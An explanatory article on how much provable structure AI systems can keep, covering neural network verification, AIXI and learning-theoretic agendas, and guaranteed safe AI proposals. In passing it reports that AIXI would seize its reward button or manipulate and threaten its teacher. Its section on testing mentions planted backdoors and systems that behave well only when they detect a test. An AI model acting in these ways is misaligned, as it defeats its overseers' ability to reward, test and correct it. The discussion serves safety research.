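# Formal design and black-box training in AI: how much provable structure competitive systems can keep

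## What white-box, black-box and formal mean for an AI system

Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways, and many systems mix the two. They can write out the steps by which the system reaches a decision, as a programmer does for payroll software. Or they can choose only a general form, usually a neural network, and let a training procedure fill in the details from data. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Hand-written software is sometimes simple enough that its makers can prove it correct. Trained networks do far better at tasks such as recognising images or writing prose, but not even their makers can explain in much detail how they arrive at an answer. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much provable structure a system can keep while staying competitive, meaning that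 it does its task about as well and as cheaply as the best system built without that structure.

A black-box system is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose inner workings nobody can explain well enough to predict that behaviour. In a white-box system, people understand the inner workings well enough to predict and check the behaviour. Access to the weights alone does not make a network white-box, because a person can print out every weight of a language model without learning anything about what it will write. Researchers dispute how far such access helps. A formal method is a technique for stating a property mathematically and then proving or refuting it for every case covered.

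### From written rules to trained networks

In the 1980s much of commercial AI consisted of expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that people wrote by hand. One of the best known, XCON, configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It performed well enough but was becoming increasingly hard to change, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). Machine learning removed the need to write such rules. During the 2010s deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of weights, overtook hand-designed methods in vision, speech and translation. The language models that followed consist almost entirely of trained networks.

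Safety researchers worried about this trade-off early on. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared machine learning, evolutionary algorithms (which breed programs by random variation and selection) and logical methods. It reported a common view that many of the most useful methods were also among the least transparent. Engineers can only run tests on an opaque system, but with a transparent one they can also inspect the design and perhaps prove things about it, as others had already done for flight control software, pacemakers and compilers. The survey also noted that formal methods were slow and hard to use, and that a proof could be no better than the specifier's ability to foresee hazards. Even the developers of CICS, a software project well known for using such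 methods, applied them to only about 10 per cent of it.

### Three questions behind one spectrum

MIRI arranged systems along a spectrum from black box to transparent, but added a doubt: a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, yet it is much less clear which is easier to understand when each has 100,000. The doubt arises because the spectrum combines three questions: whether someone designed the mechanism or training produced it, whether a person can understand it, and whether anyone has proved a stated property of it. The answers can differ, although they tend to agree because people find it easier to understand what they wrote and to prove things about what they understand.

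XCON was a designed system that people struggled to read. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, traced such difficulty in expert systems generally to rules whose function was poorly specified, so that a maintainer could see what a rule did without knowing what it was for. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided readability into whether a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the learning algorithm has known guarantees, such as reaching a unique solution. A long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to work through in full than a compact neural network.

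The opposite case is a trained network that nobody can interpret by reading it, but that has a proven property. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to set drug doses from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and about 9,000 weights, and a doctor would learn nothing from reading them. Yet they proved that the drug's concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however long the treatment lasts, in their model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The network is a demonstration, not a clinical tool. The proof covers only overdose, so it would also hold for a network that never prescribed any of the drug.

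Five systems, some of them hypothetical, show how the answers combine.

| System | Designed or trained? | Can a person understand it? | Proof of a stated property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified flight controller | Designed | Yes, for specialists | Yes, relative to a model of the aircraft |
| Short learned decision list | Trained, in a form fixed in advance | Yes, if read from the top | Not by default, but easy to check |
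| Chess engine with a learned evaluation | Search designed, evaluation trained | The search yes, the evaluation no | Legal play follows from the design; nothing on the quality of a move |
| Language model behind a verified guard | Guard designed, model trained | The guard yes, the model no | Yes, for what the guard controls |
| Bare language model | Trained | No | No, for the behaviour that matters |

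A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches gives the answer. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that this rule alone does not explain the answer, which also depends on every earlier rule having failed to match. To understand why rule ten applied, for example, a reader also has to read the nine rules before it.

The chess engine and the guarded language model show why a single label per system is misleading. A guard is a simple, separately checked component that blocks or replaces the actions of a learned component, and a proof about the guard can hold even if the model behind it is opaque. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that the guarantees in guaranteed safety by design may cover only some modules of a system. The bare language model has no such module, and *Bounding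 the Black Box* (2026) concludes that existing formal verification methods do not extend to networks of that size.

In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) draw comparable distinctions for systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning. They use four scales: how explicit the reasoning is, what assurances the system offers, how well people and the system can exchange information, and how much the system learns from data. They say that AlphaGo, the Go program that combined a trained network with a designed search, cannot break the rules of the game but also cannot explain why a move looks promising.

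### Proof and testing

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that f(x) has property P for every input x in a set X, where f is the system. Testing checks only some inputs in X, so it doesn't establish whether P holds for the rest.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two networks small enough to check by hand. Each takes two numbers and has three hidden ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The first network outputs max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which equals x₁ if x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs and prove that the network always computes the maximum. The second network has the same shape but less tidy weights. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it would pass both tests if the tester allowed an error of 0.05. For (4, 93) it outputs 92.79,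 an error of 0.21. The error at (0, 0) is also too large, since the output is 0.07, but the tester would find it only by choosing to test that input.

Passing tests, however many, supports only a statistical claim about a system, although a single failure is enough to refute a "for every" claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. One may infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but the evidence is weak, because a car that failed exactly that often would still have about a 37 per cent chance of covering the distance without a failure. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, and it could stop holding if other drivers grew more aggressive around self-driving cars once they were used to them. An adversary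 who searches for inputs that cause failures deliberately breaks this assumption. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

Proofs also have limits, one of which is that they hold only within the set X. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a team's attempt to verify an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The team tried to prove that neural networks standing in for the system's large tables of advice would keep two aircraft apart, but the proof failed for the full operating range. They then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and, for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, obtained a proof after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found a near collision at 964 feet per second,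 so a reader would learn very little from the word "verified" without the speed range.

The other limit of a proof is that its mathematics may not match the machine. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug that went unnoticed for two decades in a short search program from a well-known textbook. The textbook's author, the computer scientist Jon Bentley, had both proved the program correct and tested it. The program finds the midpoint of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a typical machine integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so with lists of about a billion entries the sum can overflow and turn negative. The proof assumed integers with no upper limit, and nobody in the 1980s tested lists that long. Bloch concluded that programmers need both proofs and tests, and that even the two together are not enough.

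### A car in a crosswind

A proof about an AI system's effects in the world requires a model of that world, as well as the system and the property to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues name three components. The specification precisely states the property the system must satisfy. The world model mathematically describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, and Daggitt and colleagues note that some tools give up the guarantee of settling every case so that they can handle larger networks. A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a stated property and that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the more complicated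 program that found it.

Daggitt and colleagues illustrate how the parts fit together with the example of a neural network steering a car along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step of their world model, the wind speed changes by at most 1, the car's sideways position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and a sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading, s, and the previous one, r, and outputs a change in velocity, c. The specification is that the car never leaves the road, whose edges are 3 units either side of the middle.

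The specification concerns the car, but a tool that verifies networks has no model of the car. It can instead check a property of the network alone that would be sufficient for the specification: whenever s and r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, c + 2s − r must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 comes from working out the car's next position. If the wind held steady and the network did nothing, the car would repeat its last sideways move and end up at twice its latest position minus the one before. With the network's steering c, the latest sensor reading s and the previous reading r, the next position is c + 2s − r, plus the change in wind and the sensor errors. The change in wind contributes at most 1. The error in the latest reading counts twice and contributes at most 0.5, and the older error contributes at most 0.25. The total therefore stays below 3 if the network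 keeps c + 2s − r below 1.25 in size. A car that has been on the road for two consecutive steps is then still on it at the next step, and so at every later step.

A program called Marabou checks whether the network has the property. People write the argument about the road in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. That argument holds for any controller with the property, trained or not. Nobody has to understand the network, and Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that the guarantee stands even if the AI remains uninterpretable.

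The world model does have to be right, because the theorem would no longer hold if a gust changed the wind speed by 2 in one step. The certificate is also incomplete. The theorem prover can recheck the argument about the road, but users have to trust Marabou's answer and the software that translates between the two tools. Daggitt and colleagues expect that network verifiers that output checkable proofs could close this gap.

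Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, had earlier divided the work in a similar way for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the regions of failure in others.

### Where the views part

Five approaches would keep some of this structure in advanced AI, each in a different place. The most demanding is to derive an AI from theory before anyone builds it. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Its supporters would let a trained AI act only with a proof about its effects. Others would leave the learned part alone and surround it with a simple verified guard. A fourth group wants learned models that are interpretable by construction, with their form restricted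 in advance so that people can read them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to recover structure after training by reverse engineering a network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Opponents of all five approaches think that testing and training are the practical route and that proofs will play a small part.

They disagree about whether designed structure makes a system less capable, and about how large a neural network anyone can verify and for what. They also disagree about whether people can write down the properties that matter, and about what changes now that AI writes proofs cheaply.

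## The view that an AI should be derived from theory before it is built

Some safety researchers think that if much depends on how an AI behaves, people should understand it before they run it. They don't consider good behaviour in tests sufficient, because a system can behave well for reasons that later stop applying. *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (2018), a short post by an organiser of an alignment research prize, argues for this view by comparing alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want) to building a bridge. The builders stand on the near bank with mathematics, physics and computer science, which they understand. The far bank holds empathy, respect and human values, which would make excellent building material if anyone knew how they worked inside.

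Machine learning seems to offer a shortcut, since a network could learn to imitate human values without anybody understanding them. The post casts doubt on this approach with cases in which an imitation passes many tests but still lacks something important. Tiny deliberate changes to an input can make a network that looks reliable fail. An AI might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is powerful. A computer copy of a person might act like the original but experience nothing.

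One commenter replied that people may never be able to write down a theory of their own values. Researchers could still prove things about the learning algorithm, the commenter argued, and so have grounds to trust its results without being able to read them. The author agreed that this was possible but thought it very hard. The steering network in the crosswind example is a small instance of this, because its proof did not require anyone to understand the weights. The argument from imitation therefore shows that people need some reason beyond test results to trust a system, but not that they must fully understand its mechanism.

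### Three programmes with different aims

MIRI's agent-foundations programme tried to clarify what an agent is. Textbook theory places the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, whereas a real AI is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problems this causes. The programme's best-known result is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI wanted this work to produce better concepts that others might later use in a design.

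Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, wants to be able to prove theorems about AI designs. The goal set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI is aligned. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a security proof reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold. The system can still be unsafe if they don't, for example because a user chooses a birthday as a password.

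Conjecture, a London company, had a more modest aim when it proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. Its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wanted systems that solve problems the way people do, so that engineers could predict what a system would be unable to do. They did not promise an AI that shares human values. A cognitive emulation system could contain trained networks, as long as its designers kept the parts nobody understood small.

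### AIXI, an agent defined in one line

Kosoy's starting point is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI seeks as much reward as possible in an environment about which it knows only that some computer program could produce it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version. In each cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until the agent's life ends after cycle m. Each possible environment is a program q, with a length of ℓ(q) bits, which runs on a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The weight w of a complete history is

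w = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

and AIXI's choice in cycle k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

where the brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The weight favours simple explanations: a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out of the sum, and that is all AIXI's learning consists of. The rest of the formula is planning. AIXI averages over what it might observe next, picks the best action for each case, and repeats this to the end of its life.

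Nobody can run this agent, because the sum covers every program and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. A problem is called limit computable if an algorithm can eventually settle on the right answer, even if its users never know when it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI with an infinite future is not even limit computable under Hutter's original definition of value. One obstacle is that no such algorithm can always settle whether two actions are exactly tied. The other is that the definition makes the calculation conditional on the agent surviving for ever. Leike and Hutter avoided both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by redefining value. Their version is limit computable, but there is still no deadline by which its answer can be trusted.

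Researchers have built rough approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

AIXI's definition is complete, but it does not include the interests of the people around the agent. Suppose its programmers press a button to reward it when they like what it does. *Embedded Agency* points out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want, and that building the button into the agent does not remove the motive. Hutter himself lists manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among AIXI's likely behaviours. *Embedded Agency* describes an alternative agent that judges each plan by its current estimate of what people value. This agent has no reason to seize a button, but somebody has to specify how it should form the estimate.

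AIXI can also act badly by its own standard of reward if its prior, the initial weights it gives to possible worlds, comes from a poor choice of universal machine. For any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a prior that gives most of its weight to a world where the first departure from that policy brings zero reward forever. This world looks just like the alternatives while AIXI follows the policy, so no observation counts against it. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration reduces such failures. Exploration is dangerous, though, when some mistakes cannot be undone.

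### Regret and traps

An agent's regret in an environment is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the agent's own. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some limit in every environment in a stated class. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and in this precise sense the agent learns.

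Suppose an agent's first choice, A or B, fixes its reward for all of 1,000 steps. In world 1, A gives a reward of 1 at every step and B gives 0. In world 2 the rewards are reversed, and the agent does not know which world it is in. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected total in world 1 is 1,000p. The best policy there earns 1,000, so the agent's regret is 1,000(1 − p). Its regret in world 2 is 1,000p. The two regrets add up to 1,000 for any p, so at least one must be 500 or more. Choosing by a fair coin flip makes both exactly 500.

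The agent learns from the first reward which world it is in, but by then no action can change its later rewards. With T steps the figure becomes T/2, so no policy can keep its regret growing more slowly than T in both worlds. An agent that could choose again at every step could try A once, switch if the reward was 0, and lose at most 1.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to time. AIXI's environments include both of the worlds above, so no regret bound holds for all of them. Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, or let the agent start again after each episode. Kosoy objects that algorithms that rely on restarting explore at random and eventually enter every trap they meet, which would be unacceptable in surgery or in controlling a spacecraft.

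A prior at least gives the agent a reason to choose. If it puts 90 per cent on world 1, it should choose A, and its regret averaged over the prior is 100. Its regret in world 2 is still 1,000, so the prior supports a claim only about the average, not about the world the agent is actually in. Even the average is hard to optimise in general. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that once traps are possible, approximating the best policy for a prior is NP-hard even with a handful of simple hypotheses. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

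Kosoy's 2019 paper instead adds the assumption that the agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and repeatedly picks one at random according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis, but hands the decision to the advisor when it cannot yet tell whether the policy's action is safe. In the two-world case, the advisor would make the first choice and regret would be zero. In general, if the agent's planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of decisions handed over grows about tenfold.

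*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised agent in the style of AIXI. The agent can never rule out that something new will bring a severe, lasting penalty, and it defers to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low. It asks for help less and less often over time. Both results depend on someone who already knows how to avoid traps. A surgeon may be able to fill that role for a surgical robot, but it is much less clear who could do so for an AI that faces situations no person has met.

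Removing traps does not make learning easy either. Kosoy describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types the right string of bits, and lets it start again after every mistake. A 20-bit password takes 20 bits to describe, yet an agent that knows nothing about it needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Kosoy had hoped for bounds showing that worlds that are simple to describe are also quick to learn, but this example rules out the most natural form of such bounds.

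### What the learning-theoretic agenda has proved

Most of the agenda's recent results address a different gap, which is that regret bounds usually assume the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent is too small to represent its environment that completely. The assumption is especially doubtful when the environment contains other agents, since Alice cannot fully simulate Bob while Bob is simulating Alice. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism in response. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a partial description of the world that allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst of them.

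For example, suppose the agent knows only that option 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and option 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent takes option 2, and its benchmark over 1,000 rounds is a total reward of 400. This guarantee covers more environments than an ordinary one because it is weaker in each. If option 1 in fact pays out 70 per cent of the time and option 2 pays out 40 per cent, an agent that always takes option 2 has no regret by this measure, although it could have earned 700 from option 1.

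*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for a broad class of robust decision problems, but does not show that a computer could reach them in reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) prove that one can in a special case. In each round the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome. The hypothesis, which the learner does not know, constrains the average outcome through linear equations. A first version of their algorithm plays the same option for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and expands its estimate of the possible outcomes if the average falls outside it. Over T rounds, regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Their main algorithm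 reduces this to roughly √T, or about 1,000, and no algorithm can do much better.

The algorithm is an advance because it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight extensions are NP-hard, and they call the work a small step. Their setting also has no traps, because no choice affects which options or outcomes are available later.

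Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on similarly small problems. In one test, the option that usually scored higher could lose the agent 1,000 points in risky worlds. An ordinary Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent, when it was actually 99 per cent, had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior also had a median regret of 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came entirely from not having to trust a prior. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it miss nearly all of the available gain, and its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the worlds were mostly safe.

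### What became of the programmes

MIRI moved away from this research over several years. According to a 2019 note on its website, one researcher had lost confidence in updateless decision theory, an earlier MIRI proposal for how an agent should choose, and had turned towards learning theory of Kosoy's kind. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says logical induction may have a role in a future theory, but notes that its guarantees hold only in the limit and come with no useful rate of learning. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

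MIRI's leaders still believed that theory was necessary. MIRI's Nate Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a science of artificial minds. He also thought that such a science would probably make AI more powerful well before it made AI safe.

Conjecture's 2023 proposal described what cognitive emulation should achieve, but gave no architecture that outsiders could build and test. Kosoy's agenda, by contrast, has continued to produce theorems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supported it through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* page now marks Kosoy's project as closed, along with several others in the same group, so the label alone is weak evidence of how ARIA judged the work.

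The obvious objection is that none of these programmes has produced a competitive system. AIXI's approximations played simple games and the infra-Bayesian agent chose between two options, while trained networks became the most capable AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the AIXI framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but concedes that the framework is not the main driver of modern AI. Soares accepts much of this. Developers have accepted the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat human design, and Soares expects that the fastest way to build more capable systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

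Kosoy replies that experiments alone cannot show how far their results will carry over to new scales and designs. An engineer who knows what heat and work are reasons better about engines, even without calculating anything. The theory might also describe trained networks. Kosoy finds it plausible that today's deep learning methods already approximate the kind of prior that researchers on the agenda are looking for. *From AGI to ASI* similarly treats the training of language models as a limited version of the prediction central to AIXI.

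If so, the programme could be valuable without producing a system that competes with trained ones. It would then need theorems about networks that other people have already built, but its current theorems are about much simpler learners. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained to be done and that it was hard to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

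## The view that a trained AI should act only with a proof about its effects

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would let developers train an AI by whatever method works best, but would let it act only with a proof that its effects stay within agreed limits. They do not want to wait for a general theory of intelligent agents. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, named this family of proposals in 2024. Tegmark and Omohundro had already advocated provable safety, and their own proposals differ from the common framework in important ways.

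### How the three components fit together

In the formal definition, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen so far. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns the probabilities of the possible next states and observations. It may return a set of probability distributions when nobody knows which one is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the policy and world model together, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

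A world model often has to include people, whose behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could cover the range of possible human actions without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier should then check every case.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
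|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
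| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
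| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The car in the crosswind had a level 3 specification and roughly a level 9 verifier. The levels don't measure feasibility, and critics doubt that anyone can write adequate specifications and world models for open-ended settings. The components also limit one another. For example, a level 9 verifier paired with a level 1 world model would prove exact statements about a simulator that nobody understands.

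### Why tests would not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find faults, and they want testing to continue alongside work on proofs. They argue that a clean test record is weak statistical evidence, and that tests may never reach some faults. Somebody could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is as hard to detect as a good cipher is to break. A system might recognise the test environment and behave well only there. Powerful AI is also likely to change the conditions that its testers assumed. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that users build programs that call a model repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any tester can sample.

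They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineering theory improved. This is good evidence for designing with an explicit model of the forces involved, but weaker evidence for formal proof, because civil engineers achieved most of that improvement without it.

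### Untrusted search, trusted checking

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on certificates so that people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. But a 300-line program can check a proof written in Metamath, a language for computer-checked mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. They would therefore let an AI use any method to write a program and the proof that the program meets its specification, but would not let it write the checker.

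They expect AI to get better at the search partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have about a trillion candidates, while two independent 20-step proofs would have about two million in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal goes beyond the common framework in two ways. They want hardware that cannot run any program without a valid proof, so that a DNA synthesiser or a powerful chip would enforce the rules itself. They also expect that the most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks. Training would discover an algorithm, and an AI would then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. They predict no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks comes from how they learn, not how they run. This depends on whether anyone can turn what a large network has learned into code that a verifier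 can handle. They concede that an AI might already need to be as capable as a person to write out all its own knowledge in this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated in some way, which a capable adversary may find. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a proof that exists. A device with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof that went through them one by one would be useless. A system can be safe even if no one ever finds a proof, and some flaws may be too hard for any adversary to discover.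 The argument gives a good reason to want proofs against strong adversaries, but it does not show that every other path fails.

They also say that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. As with Bentley's search program, the proof holds for the real machine only if its assumptions match that machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs to cover chips, sensors and tampering as well.

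### One certificate, worked in full

Suppose an AI controls a plant whose danger level is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step, a level from 1 to 9 rises by one with probability 0.3 and falls by one with probability 0.7. Once the level reaches 0, it stays there. Level 10 is unsafe. The plant starts at level 3, and its operators will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching level 10.

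The certificate is a formula that gives each level x a value:

V(x) = (7/3)^(x − 10)

The value is 1 at level 10 and smaller, but always positive, below it. One step up multiplies it by 7/3 and one step down multiplies it by 3/7. From any level between 1 and 9, the expected value after the next move is therefore

0.3 × (7/3) × V(x) + 0.7 × (3/7) × V(x) = 0.7 V(x) + 0.3 V(x) = V(x)

At level 0 the value does not change, and for this calculation a run stops when it reaches level 10. The expected value therefore never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists supermartingales among the certificates that a guaranteed safe system could use.

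Now let p be the probability that the plant has reached level 10 within n moves. Runs that have reached it contribute a value of 1 to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than 0, so the average value after n moves is at least p. It is also no greater than the starting value, V(3). Therefore

p ≤ V(3) = (7/3)^(−7) ≈ 0.0027

or about 0.27 per cent. Nothing in the argument depends on n, so the limit covers all future time. The exact risk is about 0.24 per cent, which means the certificate gives away very little.

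A checker can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic that V is never negative, equals 1 at level 10 and satisfies the equation at the nine levels in between. In a realistic system with many continuous quantities, the hard part is finding a suitable formula, which supporters would leave to an AI.

Suppose, however, that the true probability of a rise is 0.4. The risk of reaching level 10 is then about 4.2 per cent, nearly sixteen times the certified limit and well above what the operators would accept. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a probability of 0.3, which is wrong for this plant. At 0.4, the expected value of V rises by about 19 per cent with each move.

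One can address this within the framework by proving the property for a set of world models. The formula W(x) = 1.5^(x − 10) has an expected value that never rises for any upward probability up to 0.4, even if the probability changes from move to move. The same reasoning then gives a limit of 1.5^(−7), or about 5.9 per cent. The operators would rightly reject the plant under this certificate. But with the wider set, they would also reject a plant whose true upward probability was 0.3, unless they could measure that probability more precisely. With the proof, they need evidence about the world model instead of the system's behaviour.

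Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the chance of model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 90 per cent, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε. They also suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup controller if they appear. In this example, a run lasts about 13 moves on average when the upward probability is 0.4, which is too few to distinguish 0.4 from 0.3 with any confidence, so a monitor would need data from many runs.

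### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its main page, set out to turn these ideas into working systems. Dalrymple, its first director, published the plan in February 2024, and work began in mid-2024. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI would help experts write a world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that those proofs could cover. If the proof failed for the main controller, a backup with stronger guarantees but lower performance would take over.

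Dalrymple designed the parts of the programme to answer three objections. The first was that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, so ARIA would offer languages and software for writing models, specifications and certificates. The second was that certified AI could not compete, so researchers in the machine-learning part would train a controller for an important system in simulation, prove a limit on its risk, and show that it performed better than uncertified controllers. The third was that nobody would use such a system, so ARIA wanted an organisation to run one in production. Candidate uses included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

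Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives of countries and companies competing over AI. In a simple game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. This held if the necessary research took less than about 15 years and safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

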